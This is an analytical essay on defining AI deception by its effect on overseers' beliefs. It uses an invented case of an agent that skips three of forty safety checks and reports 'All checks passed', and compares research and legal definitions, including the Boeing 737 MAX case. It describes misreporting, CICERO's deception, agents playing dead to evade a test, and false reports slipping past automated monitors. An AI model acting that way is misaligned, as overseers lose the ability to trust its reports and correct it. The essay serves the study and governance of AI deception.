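# Whose false belief, and what caused it: applying rules that define AI deception by its effect on overseers

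## What a belief-induction rule says and what it leaves unsaid

AI deception is behaviour by an AI system that leads a person or another program to believe something false. Much of the concern is about deception of the system's overseers, the people and programs that check it. A developer tests a new model before releasing it, an outside evaluator may test it again, and a regulator may read the results. Most safety measures depend on these overseers knowing what the system has done.

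Some researchers and lawmakers have tried to identify deception by its effect on its audience. A belief-induction rule counts an output as deceptive if it produces a false belief, whatever the system intended. This is harder to apply than to state, because someone has to decide whose belief counts, how to treat the belief's other causes, and whether it matters that the person may have been able to avoid it. The existing texts leave most of these questions open.

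### Why define deception by its effect

Philosophers usually define deception by the deceiver's intent. The survey *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports an account in which the deceiver deliberately tries to make someone believe a false proposition. Only something that can have intentions can deceive in this sense, and researchers disagree about whether AI systems can have them. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, find it hard to say whether AI systems literally have beliefs and desires, so their definition does not depend on the answer. They argue that, for reducing risk, it is enough to know whether a system shows systematic patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human.

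Someone who grants that AI systems have intentions must still prove that a system had a particular one. The obvious evidence is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. Some researchers treat it as a record of what the model believes and intends to do. Chen and colleagues are unsure whether these traces amount to real intentions. Park and colleagues give a reason for doubt. When researchers asked one model to predict who had committed a crime, it wrote an elaborate justification for its choice of suspect, but measurements showed that the suspects' race had driven the choice.

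Intention is still hard to leave out entirely. The best-known example in Park and colleagues is CICERO, Meta's system for playing the alliance game Diplomacy. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there, then told Germany that it was ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated because of the order of the messages. Their definition would apply without premeditation, because England came to believe something false and CICERO's messages were part of a pattern that served its goal of winning. But readers find the example convincing largely because it looks planned, and few overseers will have such a clear transcript.

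Looking to effects also shifts what must be proved, from what happened inside the system to what the overseer believed and whether the system caused that belief. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (The Future Society, 2026) reports that participants in a closed-door session in London in December 2025 thought it a significant challenge to prove that an AI system had caused a specific psychological harm. They were discussing manipulation of the public, particularly children. An overseer's belief should be easier to document, since overseers follow procedures and sign records, but it would still be necessary to prove that the system caused it.

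### A report on forty checks

Suppose a developer has an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps by itself, run 40 safety checks on a new model. Thirty-seven checks pass, and the agent skips the other three. It then writes the summary "All checks passed" and attaches a log that lists the skipped checks.

A reviewer at the company reads only the summary and approves the model's release. A second engineer there has read the log. The report is also passed by an automated monitor, a program, often an AI model, that reads another system's outputs and passes or flags them. A regulator receives the reviewer's note, which repeats the summary.

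These facts don't explain why the agent wrote "all". It may have counted only the checks that ran, in which case 37 out of 37 did pass. Its training may have rewarded tidy summaries over accurate ones. Or a fault may have dropped the skipped checks between the log and the summary. A belief-induction rule is attractive because a tribunal could reach a finding without choosing among these explanations.

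### Four wordings

Park and colleagues state their definition three times, with small variations that hardly matter. In the abstract, deception is the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of "some outcome other than the truth". Elsewhere, "production" replaces "inducement", the beliefs arise "in others", and the outcome is one "other than saying what is true". More importantly, "others" could be anybody. The explanation of the definition mentions users, but in one example the deceived party is a safety test. Digital agents learned to play dead so that the test would not remove them for replicating too fast.

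The word "systematic" excludes an isolated error, and the clause about outcomes excludes a system that aims at accuracy and misses. The single summary of the forty checks would therefore not be enough to show that the definition is met. A tribunal would also want to know whether the agent's other reports regularly leave out skipped checks, and what its training rewarded. The definition and its explanation do not match exactly. The explanation refers to behaviour that tends to create false beliefs, which can include behaviour that misleads nobody on a particular occasion.

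In March 2024, a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists from China, the West and elsewhere, produced a narrower text, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. It lists "red lines", things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Four of them concern self-copying or self-improvement without human approval, the seeking of power, help with weapons of mass destruction, and serious cyberattacks. Another, headed "Deception", is that no system "should be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of those four.

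This wording does name the overseers, but it also requires their misunderstanding to concern the system that causes it. The agent in the invented case reports on a different model, so the Beijing line would not apply. The subject would fit if the agent were testing its own next version and the skipped checks covered self-copying. Even then, "consistently" would rule out a finding based on one report, while "able" would allow a finding against a system that had so far misled no one outside a test. Summaries easily lose these limits. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), an announcement from the organisation behind the meeting's host, describes the scientists as opposing systems that can "deceive their creators", which omits both the regulators and the restriction to the other red lines.

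Chen and colleagues offer the most exact text. They borrow from the study of animal signals, where biologists describe bluffing and mimicry without crediting the animal with a plan. At time *t* a signaler sends a signal *Y* to a receiver, who forms a belief *X* and takes an action *A*. The signal is deceptive if:

1. the action brings the signaler a gain, actual or potential;
2. the action is a rational response given the belief, on some model of rationality that allows for limited time and information;
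3. the belief is out of line with the signaler's own belief.

The third condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaler's, and Chen and colleagues note that the receiver's belief may even be true. Yet when they explain the definition, they describe signals that systematically induce *false* beliefs. These two standards can give different results. Suppose a fault had wiped the skips from all the agent's records before it wrote the summary. The reviewer's belief would be false, but it would match whatever the agent had in place of a belief, so the third condition would not be met. If instead all 40 checks had run and the agent's records wrongly showed three skips, the condition would be met even though the reviewer's belief was true. A definition that avoids intentions therefore still needs some account of what an AI system believes, such as the formal one that Ward and colleagues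 have proposed.

The fourth text is a law, California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, which covers frontier models (those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations). Its list of "critical safety incidents" includes a model using "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The clause excludes tests meant to provoke such behaviour, and it applies only if the manner of the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe here means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage.

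SB 53 does not define "deceptive techniques", and the clause does not mention belief. "To subvert" might describe what the techniques achieve or what they are for, so a tribunal could as easily read the clause as a rule about purpose as a belief-induction rule. The consequence is also mild. The developer, which is the party the model deceived, must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. That period begins only when the developer no longer holds the false belief, so a deception that is never discovered never triggers the deadline.

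The same statute forbids developers to make "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Its clause on deceptive models has no equivalent of either standard.

| Text | Whose belief | What causal link | What is expected of the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | "Others", including users and, in one example, a safety test | Systematic inducement, in pursuit of an outcome other than truth | Nothing stated |
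| IDAIS | Designers or regulators | An ability to cause misunderstanding consistently, about the system's own danger | Nothing stated |
| Chen and colleagues | Any receiver: a person, an evaluation program or another AI system | The signal induces the belief, and the action that follows benefits the signaler or could do so | To act rationally on the belief, however it arose |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, by implication | Use of deceptive techniques to subvert controls or monitoring | No care in reading; a report within 15 days of discovery |

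### Red-line texts since Beijing

Later drafters have not filled the last column, and some copied what was there. The scientists' next statement, the IDAIS *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice later in 2024, refers developers back to the Beijing red lines. In 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeated the deception clause of California's SB 53 word for word. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, quotes the phrase "uses deceptive techniques" from the Act. Illinois did change the deadline to 72 hours, starting when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. This sets a standard for how an overseer should form the belief that deception happened, but it doesn't address the belief that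 the deception produced.

Other texts speak of deception more loosely. The Shanghai statement of July 2025, as quoted in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), warns that future systems "may deceive humans and escape our control". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from September 2025, refers to "deceptive and harmful behavior" that some systems have already shown. Both are warnings, and nobody could apply them to the forty checks.

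A third group of definitions again depends on the system's aims. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the United States Congress in September 2025, defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour "to deceive human designers or operators", and its examples include attempts to subvert oversight. An attempt can fail, so this wording can apply even if no overseer believed anything false. The word "human" also excludes automated monitors. At the London session, The Future Society recorded concern about "Deceptive Behavior Due to Hidden Objectives", one of several ideas that drew support without full consensus. A rule that used that phrase would require proof of the hidden objective, and the session's participants doubted that current monitoring tools can reveal what a powerful system is really pursuing.

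### From output to decision

All these texts condense a process with at least four stages: output, reading, belief and decision. The agent supplies the output, which here is a summary and a log, and the overseer contributes to every later stage.

A reader chooses what to open and decides what the words mean. The reviewer opens only the summary and takes "all" to mean the 40 checks on the list, though another reader might take it to mean the 37 that ran. Background knowledge then affects what the reviewer believes. A reviewer who had previously caught this agent leaving skipped checks out of its reports would give the same sentence less weight. The decision also depends on things the agent may not have influenced, such as company policy, a deadline, or a view that three missing checks out of 40 are tolerable. A reviewer who held that view would have approved the release anyway, and causal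 tests are meant to handle such cases.

The only thing Chen and colleagues require of the receiver is that the action be rational given the belief. The belief need not be rational given the signal. A careless reader can therefore count as deceived, while a careful reader who acts irrationally might not. Suppose the reviewer had opened the log, seen the word "skipped" three times, and taken it to mean "passed quickly". Approval would still be rational given that belief, so the second condition would hold. Now suppose the reviewer had sensibly formed the belief from a summary with no log attached, but then also waived an unrelated security review. The waiver would be irrational even given the belief that all 40 checks passed, so the condition would fail for that action.

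One defense of the definition is that leaving the log closed is an action, which the reviewer takes because of an earlier belief that summaries are reliable. Since the definition applies across time steps, a tribunal could also test whether that action was rational. This works in principle, but Chen and colleagues do not use the definition that way, and it would not help with a reviewer who opens the log and misreads it.

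The better reply draws on what they say about hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce unfounded statements by mistake. To separate deception from lucky error they look for signals that recur in similar contexts, become likelier as they pay off for the system, and measurably change what receivers believe and do. A freak misreading would fail that test, because the signal does not reliably produce it. But this filter works by frequency. If most reviewers under deadline pressure read the summary and stop, the false belief is reliable, and it passes the filter whether or not those reviewers ought to have opened the log. A drafter who wants to hold overseers to some standard of care has to add it separately. (Christian Tarsney's definition comes closer, since it compares people's beliefs with those they would hold in better conditions.)

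The process from output to belief differs for the other overseers in the case. The second engineer had the same output as the reviewer but read more of it and knows the truth. The monitor went from output to decision, and it is debatable whether anything in between counts as a belief. The regulator read none of the agent's output and had the reviewer's note as evidence. One cause of the regulator's false belief is therefore the reviewer's choice not to open a log that the regulator never received.

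## Naming the overseer whose belief counts

Four overseers handled the report on the forty checks, and the verdict under a belief-induction rule can depend on which of them the rule names. The reviewer and the regulator hold the false belief, the second engineer knows the truth, and the monitor may not have beliefs at all. The Beijing wording names designers and regulators, but these usually work in organisations, and the wording does not specify when an organisation counts as misunderstanding something.

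### The reviewer or the whole developer

An individual reviewer is the easiest candidate to work with, because one identifiable person read the summary, signed the approval and can explain what they took "all" to mean. But the finding then depends on that person's account, and someone who has approved a bad release has a strong reason to say that the summary misled them. The finding also depends on who was on duty. If it had been the second engineer, the agent would have written the same summary and deceived nobody.

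Naming the developer removes the dependence on one person, and it matches how releases happen, since the company releases the model and answers for it. But a drafter then has to put the company's belief together from what its staff believe, and here they disagree. There are at least three ways to do it. The developer could count as deceived:

1. if any person responsible for checking the model holds the false belief;
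2. if the person who takes the decision holds it;
3. only if nobody in the organisation knows the truth.

The rules already disagree about the case as it stands, and small changes to the facts separate them further.

| Facts | Any responsible person | The decision-maker | Nobody aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given: the reviewer approves, the second engineer knows | Deceived | Deceived | Not deceived |
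| Roles swapped: the engineer who read the log approves, the reviewer only files the summary | Deceived | Not deceived | Not deceived |
| Nobody opens the log | Deceived | Deceived | Deceived |

The results of the first and third rules also depend on the size of the company. Suppose 20 people receive the report, and each independently has a 5% chance of forming the false belief. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Under the first rule, a large developer would regularly count as deceived by reports that nearly all its staff understood. If instead each of the 20 has a 5% chance of opening the log, the chance that somebody knows the truth is again 64%. The report would then pass under the third rule even if everyone else, including the person who approves the release, held the false belief.

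Under the third rule, a system could disclose a fact to one person with no power over the decision and then mislead everyone else. The rule does have some merit. If one office knows the truth and fails to pass it on to another, the developer has a problem with its own communications, and it seems odd to blame the AI system for that. If those failures matter, a drafter can address them in a separate provision on the overseer's care and still acknowledge that the reviewer was mistaken.

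The decision-maker rule is the best of the three, but it should also cover anyone whose job was to advise on the decision or who could have blocked it. This is because a director might sign releases on the reviewer's recommendation and have no view of her own about the forty checks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

American prosecutors faced the same problem with a real regulator. Before a US airline can fly a new aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must decide whether it is airworthy and how much training its pilots need. Separate groups with separate reporting lines make these two decisions. The Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) makes the one about training.

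The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2021 sets out the facts that Boeing admitted. The 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down. In June 2015, Boeing employees told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG) that MCAS could activate only in a high-speed, wind-up turn, a test manoeuvre that passenger flights do not normally encounter. Boeing then widened the range of speeds at which MCAS could activate from roughly Mach 0.6–0.8 to Mach 0.2–0.8, which includes the speeds around takeoff and landing. It told FAA airworthiness staff about the change, but not the AEG.

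On August 16, 2016, the AEG provisionally settled on "Level B" training, which pilots could complete on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing wanted to avoid the alternative, time in a full-flight simulator. That November, the plane's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, was flying a simulator when MCAS appeared to activate at low speed. He wrote to a colleague, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Over the next two months, he twice asked the AEG to leave MCAS out of its training report, saying it operated outside normal flight. The AEG agreed, and published the report in July 2017 with Level B training and no mention of MCAS.

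A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The AEG learned of the wider speed range only after the first crash.

Prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to defer the case for three years. Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, made up of $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for the victims' families and a penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled Boeing's own estimate of what it had saved by avoiding simulator training.

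People in the rest of the FAA also differed in what they knew. Fox Business' *Boeing kept FAA in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes* quotes a finding by the Transportation Department's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, that flight-test staff knew about the revision, while key certification engineers and the people who approved training levels said they did not. The test pilots had known since the summer of 2016, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. So some key engineers were unaware of the revision even on the airworthiness side, which Boeing had told.

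The FAA was not deceived under the rule that nobody may be aware, because its test pilots knew. It was deceived under either of the other rules, because the AEG both held the false belief and made the training decision. The prosecutors in effect treated the decision-maker's belief as the one that counted. The 2021 agreement describes the deceived party as the AEG throughout, and when the U.S. Department of Justice proposed a guilty plea in 2024, it again specified the AEG's "lawful function". What the other officials knew did affect the remedy, since the agreement lists Boeing's disclosure to them among the reasons for not imposing an independent compliance monitor. In a brief supporting the plea, Boeing (2024) called the AEG "a component of the FAA" and pointed out that other Boeing employees had told the airworthiness officials. It seems sensible to let those officials' knowledge affect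 the remedy but not the judgment of whether the AEG was deceived. Their knowledge bears on how badly the company behaved, but it doesn't change what the people who set the training believed.

A jury heard the argument at Forkner's trial, with a different result. According to his lawyers' account, Gerger Hennessy Martin's *The Boeing 737MAX Criminal Trial* (2022), the defence was that he had not learned of the change, that the FAA knew about it, and that it was immaterial. The judge had already dismissed two of the six counts because MCAS did not meet the statutory definition of an aircraft "part", leaving four counts of wire fraud. Stacey Klein, the FAA official who had dealt with Forkner, testified that he had lied to her about when MCAS would activate. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported that the defence replied that he had told her what he knew, and that his message to his colleague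 had been a complaint about the simulator.

The jury acquitted Forkner on all four counts on March 23, 2022, after less than two hours, according to CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA*. Jurors do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether they accepted that the FAA knew or doubted that Forkner knew. Only the first reason would help someone drafting a rule about organisations. The second concerns the accused's state of mind, which a belief-induction rule leaves out. Under such a rule, Boeing could have deceived the AEG even if Forkner was honest, because the AEG's belief was false either way.

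The case against Boeing never went to trial. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records how it ended. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had breached the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal in December. The two sides replaced it with a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025, and on November 6 the judge granted the government's motion to dismiss the charge. Victims' families asked a federal appeals court to intervene, but it refused in March 2026 and declined to rehear the matter in May. Boeing's admissions therefore remain the main authority for the claim that one group can be deceived while its colleagues know the truth, and a company settling a case has little reason to contest such a point.

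### What an automated monitor believes

An automated monitor may read thousands of reports that no person opens. If a rule counts only human overseers' beliefs, an agent that gets a false report past the monitor has deceived nobody under that rule, because no person read the report. This is a good reason to include monitors, but including them requires some account of what it means for a program to believe something.

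Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, offer one that depends only on behaviour. An agent believes a proposition if:

1. it acts as though it knew that the proposition was true; and
2. it would have acted differently had it known that the proposition was false.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses "observed" instead of "knew". This suits a program, because an observation can be something added to the program's input.

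Both papers illustrate the definition with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which it is and chooses whether to defend or retreat. A second player sees that choice and decides whether to attack, which benefits the second player only if the signaller is weak. An attack harms the signaller enough that even a weak one does best by defending, and the second player then never attacks. When the signaller is weak, the second player falsely believes the signaller is strong. The second player acts as it would if it had observed strength, and it would have attacked if it had observed weakness.

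For the monitor, the proposition to test is that all 40 checks ran and passed. The monitor approved the report, as it would have if the proposition were true, so the first condition holds. Whether the second holds depends on how the developer set up the monitor. If it flags any report with skipped checks, it would have flagged this one if it had observed that checks were skipped, so it has a false belief. If it looks only for dangerous code, or allows up to five missing checks, it would have approved this report anyway. In that case, it has no belief about the 40 checks, and the agent has not deceived it about them.

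Ward and colleagues chose this definition partly because it avoids the argument over whether programs have minds. It can also be applied mechanically in simple settings. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checked for deception in two small games by going through every possible state of each, though they warn that this might become intractable in realistic ones. An investigator can at least rerun a real monitor on changed input, which matters for proof.

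The definition also combines believing something with acting on it, but people can hold a belief that doesn't affect what they do. Suppose a reviewer sincerely thinks that all 40 checks passed but would have tolerated three missing ones. Most of us would say she has a false belief that made no difference, but under this definition she has no such belief. A drafter who adopts the definition for monitors should therefore keep the ordinary meaning of belief for people, and ask separately whether the belief affected the decision.

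It is also unclear what counts as the monitor observing that the proposition is false. Suppose the monitor received the log as well as the summary, so that the word "skipped" appeared three times in its input, and it still passed the report. One could say that it observed the truth and ignored it, so the second condition fails. But the same monitor might have flagged a plain sentence stating that three checks did not run. The plain sentence is the better test, because it shows what the monitor does with the fact once it has identified it. A clause should specify this test, or the verdict will depend on how the investigator words the input.

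Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not be enough to identify a belief, and that treating belief as all or nothing is less precise than measuring it on a scale.

Thormann's work in progress, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, instead looks for states inside the system. It defines a belief-like state as one whose function is to combine with a goal-like state to produce behaviour that would achieve the goal if the belief were true. Changing either state must be able to change the behaviour. Even a thermostat meets this definition, though it can only have beliefs about temperature. Unlike Ward and colleagues' definition, Thormann's could recognise a belief that made no difference to the present decision. But an investigator would have to find the state inside the monitor, and researchers still dispute whether the patterns they find in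 language models count as beliefs, so Ward and colleagues' behavioural test is more practical for a tribunal.

One phrase in Thormann's definition of deception is worth borrowing because it covers preventing a true belief as well as causing a false one. The FAA's certification engineers were unaware of the change to MCAS, which is not quite the same as believing that MCAS had not changed. A rule that requires a false belief could miss their case, as well as that of a monitor that never considered the skipped checks because the summary gave it no reason to.

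### Evaluators and regulators

An outside evaluator is an attractive choice of overseer because the developer's internal confusion does not affect it. If the evaluator reads the agent's summary and believes it, the second engineer's knowledge does not matter, because she does not work for the evaluator. But evaluators often see only what the developer gives them, and may have no say in the release. If the rule covers only decision-makers, an evaluator's false belief might not count, which is another reason to include people whose job is to advise.

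It can also be hard to say who is outside. The FAA lets some manufacturers do part of its work. *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024), a court filing by families of the crash victims, describes Boeing employees who "represented the FAA within the company". The Inspector General concluded that this arrangement did not ensure that those employees were independent enough (AINonline, *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*, 2021). If a rule depends on whether anyone at the regulator knew, it matters whether such employees count as part of the regulator. If they do, a Boeing engineer with an FAA role who had worked on MCAS could make the FAA "aware" without telling anyone at the agency. An evaluator's staff who work inside an AI developer could raise the same problem. A clause should treat someone's knowledge as the evaluator's only if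 that person answers to the evaluator and is expected to report what they learn.

The regulator has the strongest claim to be on the list because it acts for the public and there may be no further check after it makes a mistake. But it should not be the only overseer named. A regulator may hear about a model late, or only in outline, and a rule that counted only its beliefs would leave out most of what happens inside the developer. Knowledge is also divided within a regulator, as in any organisation, so the decision-maker rule has to apply to it too.

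### Beliefs passed down a chain

The regulator in the invented case believes the reviewer, not the agent. If a rule counts only beliefs that an overseer forms by reading the AI system's own output, a developer could prevent its systems from ever counting as deceiving a regulator by having an employee retype their reports. A rule that counts every belief traceable to an AI system will also include false beliefs caused by rumours, misquotations and lies that people introduced along the way.

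Boeing's case has a chain of this kind. The AEG used its report to tell manufacturers what to put in pilot manuals and training materials. Because the report left out MCAS, the manuals did too, and the agreement calls relevant parts of them false and incomplete "as a result". According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Boeing also misled the AEG after the first crash, while it was investigating what its pilots had told the AEG. A second technical pilot caused the company to say in a presentation to the AEG that the two sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing MCAS from the report. This was misleading because he had not disclosed the messages in which he and Forkner discussed MCAS's wider range.

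A workable rule would count a false belief further along the chain as the agent's deception if each person who passed the content on believed it and did not substantially change it. The reviewer believed the summary and repeated it in the note, so under this rule the agent has deceived the regulator as well.

Suppose instead that the second engineer had written the note, knowing about the skipped checks. The regulator would hold the same false belief, but the engineer would have deceived the regulator, and the chain back to the agent would stop at her. The chain should also stop at the reviewer if he or she falsely wrote, "I have been through the log and all 40 checks passed." The number would still come from the agent, but the regulator would trust it because of a log review that the reviewer made up.

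A human's added lie clears the agent only of deceiving the regulator. The agent has still deceived the reviewer, and that finding stands if the rule also names the reviewer. The causal chain matters most when a rule protects only regulators.

### When the belief is assessed, and how strong it must be

Boeing's June 2015 briefing to the AEG was accurate, on the admitted facts. The AEG's belief became false later, when Boeing changed the software and nobody told the AEG anything new. Assessing the belief at the time of the briefing would therefore reveal no deception. The belief was false by August 2016, when the AEG made its provisional decision, and still false when the final report came out in July 2017. The formal definitions are little help here because the games that Sahbane and colleagues study have only one time-step.

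The best time to assess an overseer's belief is when the overseer makes the decision the output was supposed to inform. If a reviewer approves the release on Monday and opens the log on Tuesday, she was deceived, and learning the truth afterwards does not undo that. She was not deceived if she opened the log before approving. Where there are provisional and final decisions, as at the FAA, each needs its own assessment. For a monitor, the relevant moment is when it passes the output.

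The drawback of this choice is that the rule doesn't cover a false report that somebody corrects just in time, however misleading it was. The choice also means that an output that was true when the system produced it can lead to a finding of deception if the facts change before the decision. That is fair if the system was supposed to keep its overseer up to date, as Boeing's pilots were supposed to do with the AEG. Otherwise, the clause should also require the output to have been false or misleading when the system produced it.

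A clause also has to specify how confident the overseer must have been. People rarely believe a report with complete certainty, and a monitor may give it a score. Ward and colleagues' definition sets no threshold. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it were certain the claim is true, and how confident it must be to act that way depends on what it stands to lose. In the war game, the second player does better by holding back whenever the signaller is more likely than not to be strong, so a credence just above 0.5 would count as belief, though in the example it is 0.9.

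The same calculation applies to the reviewer. Suppose that releasing the model with checks missing would be 19 times as bad as delaying a release that had passed every check. If *p* is her credence that all 40 checks passed, she should approve when 19 × (1 − *p*) is less than *p*, that is, when *p* is above 0.95. If the delay were instead three times as bad as releasing with checks missing, she should approve whenever *p* is above 0.25. She might then think it quite likely that checks were missing and approve anyway. It would be strange to say that she believed the report, but she would still satisfy both conditions of the behavioural definition, since she would have held the release back had she known for certain that checks were missing.

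A fixed threshold has the opposite fault. Suppose the rule required a credence of 0.9, but the monitor passed any report it scored at 0.8 or higher. If the monitor scored a false report at 0.85, it would pass the report, yet the rule would not count this as deception. A developer could therefore record fewer deceptions by setting its pass marks just under the legal threshold.

A better clause would require a credence above one half that is also high enough for the overseer to make the decision. The monitor at 0.85 and the cautious reviewer who approved at 0.96 would then both have false beliefs. The reviewer who approved at 0.3 would not, because she was gambling on the report.

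## Choosing between the overseer's actual belief and a likely one

If a rule depends on what a particular overseer actually believed, the verdict on the agent's summary changes with the reader. To avoid this, a drafter can base the rule on what the summary was likely to make people believe, or on what a sensible reader would have taken from it. Laws against human deception have tried all of these approaches, and some do not require anyone to have believed anything.

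### Meaning, purpose and predicted effect

*Meaning, Purpose, and Cause in the Law of Deception* (Klass, 2012) sorts American laws against deception by how they identify the conduct they target. Interpretive laws prohibit untrue statements. Purpose-based laws prohibit acts done with a wrongful aim, such as hiding the truth. Causal-predictive laws regulate conduct because of its likely effect on what people believe.

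The common law of deceit is interpretive, meaning that a tribunal first decides what a statement meant by everyday standards, and then whether it was true. For the forty checks, the result would depend on the meaning of "all". Klass finds it striking that courts have so few rules for interpreting statements in deceit cases. Contract law has many interpretive rules, including one that resolves an ambiguity against whoever drafted the words, but deceit has no equivalent. Someone drafting a rule on AI deception who wants a tribunal to read "all" against the agent that wrote it would have to put that in the rule.

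Purpose-based laws can apply to people who never say anything false. In an English case of 1813, the owner of a ship kept it afloat so that a buyer would not discover its rotten hull. A tribunal applying such a law has to determine what the act was for, which is the question belief-induction rules are meant to avoid asking about AI agents.

Causal-predictive laws rely on everyday psychology, experiments or theories of how people think. Examples include rules about fine print and much of the US Federal Trade Commission's consumer protection work. A tribunal applying these laws can ignore the speaker's purpose and the literal truth of the words, but it needs evidence about readers. An agency that can commission studies is better placed to get that evidence than a judge with a single case file.

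Belief-induction rules are closest to causal-predictive laws. However, a causal-predictive law applies when a false belief is likely, whereas some belief-induction rules apply only once one has occurred. Deceit also applies only after the fact, because the victim must have justifiably relied on the false statement and lost money. Klass's classification covers only dealings between private parties, so it fits the reviewer and the outside evaluator better than the regulator.

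*The Law of Deception* (Klass, 2018) defines deception as *wrongfully* causing a false belief, so an effect on someone's beliefs is not enough by itself. In Klass's example, he carries his umbrella back to his office on a dry morning, and a colleague who knows that he follows the forecast wrongly infers that rain is coming. He does not call this deception, because he neither meant to fool her nor had a duty to prevent her mistake. Without the word "wrongfully", the definition would cover a very large number of cases. If the reviewer inferred from the agent's early finish that the checks had gone smoothly, the agent would be in Klass's position. The summary is different, because the agent's task was to report what had happened.

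### Three tests of the same summary

Suppose the developer gives the summary and the log to 100 of its reviewers. Sixty read only the summary and conclude that all 40 checks passed, and the other 40 reviewers open the log. Suppose also that the company tells reviewers to open logs and gives them enough time to do so.

| Test | What the tribunal must establish | Result for the summary |
|---|---|---|
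| Actual-effect | What this overseer believed | Deceptive if one of the 60 was on duty |
| Tendency | What overseers of this kind usually come to believe | Deceptive, whoever was on duty |
| Reasonable-reader | What a reader with the stated skill and time would have believed | Not deceptive, if that reader opens the log |

The actual-effect test stays closest to the harm, since a mistake led the developer to release a model. American law sometimes requires an actual effect. Klass summarises a 2017 Supreme Court decision as holding that false statements can support a conviction for obtaining citizenship unlawfully only if they led directly to the person's naturalisation. But a developer can apply an actual-effect test only after an overseer has made a mistake. The test also favours systems that happen to have careful overseers, even if those systems' reports are as misleading as those of other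 systems.

A developer can apply a tendency test before release by trying reports on a sample of readers, but it is hard to decide how strong the tendency must be. Misleading 60 readers in 100 seems enough, but a much weaker tendency can matter when the system writes many reports. If each report misleads one reader in ten, and 20 reviewers each read one, the chance that at least one of them forms a false belief is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A clause should therefore set the threshold by the number of reports and the harm a mistake would cause, and "more likely than not" would often be too high.

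The reasonable-reader test can contradict the tendency test because most actual readers may be less careful than a reasonable one. In the example, a summary that misleads 60% of the people who actually do the job does not count as deceptive under the reasonable-reader test. That result may be right if the aim is to make reviewers open logs, but it hides what the experiment found if the aim is to learn which AI systems leave their overseers misinformed.

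### Tarsney's informed addressee

The philosopher Christian Tarsney works out a tendency test in detail in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024). Tarsney calls a statement deceptive on some question if it tends to move its addressee's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the available information relevant to the question and has had enough time to think about it, given how hard the question is.

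These conditions do not guarantee that she understands the information or reasons well. Tarsney keeps them modest so that researchers can approximate them with real people. She endorses a belief if, from that better-informed position, she regards it as the appropriate one for her actual situation. The AI system's own mental states do not matter. Tarsney argues that a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

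Tarsney's standard is what the addressee would accept rather than what is true. He worries that a system trained to produce true or justified beliefs might mislead people for their own good, for instance by hiding evidence of vaccine side effects so that they reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. That is a good reason for caution about systems that advise the public, but it matters less when an overseer asks whether three checks ran. If the reviewer distrusted logs so much that she would still believe the false summary after studying one, Tarsney's definition would not count the summary as deceptive, even though she believed it. For plain facts like this, a drafter should use the truth as the standard and keep Tarsney's for matters of judgment, such as whether the model is safe enough to release.

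The definition can also apply to true statements. Suppose the question is whether the model would pass an outside evaluator's tests. The reviewer's credence is 0.7 before the report, and it would be 0.8 if she had all the relevant information and time to consider it. This time the agent truthfully writes "Thirty-seven checks passed". She assumes there were only 37 checks and moves to 0.95. She was 0.1 away from her informed credence and is now 0.15 away, so the report has left her worse off. If the agent tends to do this, it is deceptive.

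In general, let *p* be her starting credence, *q* her informed credence and *r* her credence after reading. When *q* is higher than *p*, the statement misleads her if *r* is below *p* or above 2*q* − *p*. In this case, the upper limit is 0.9.

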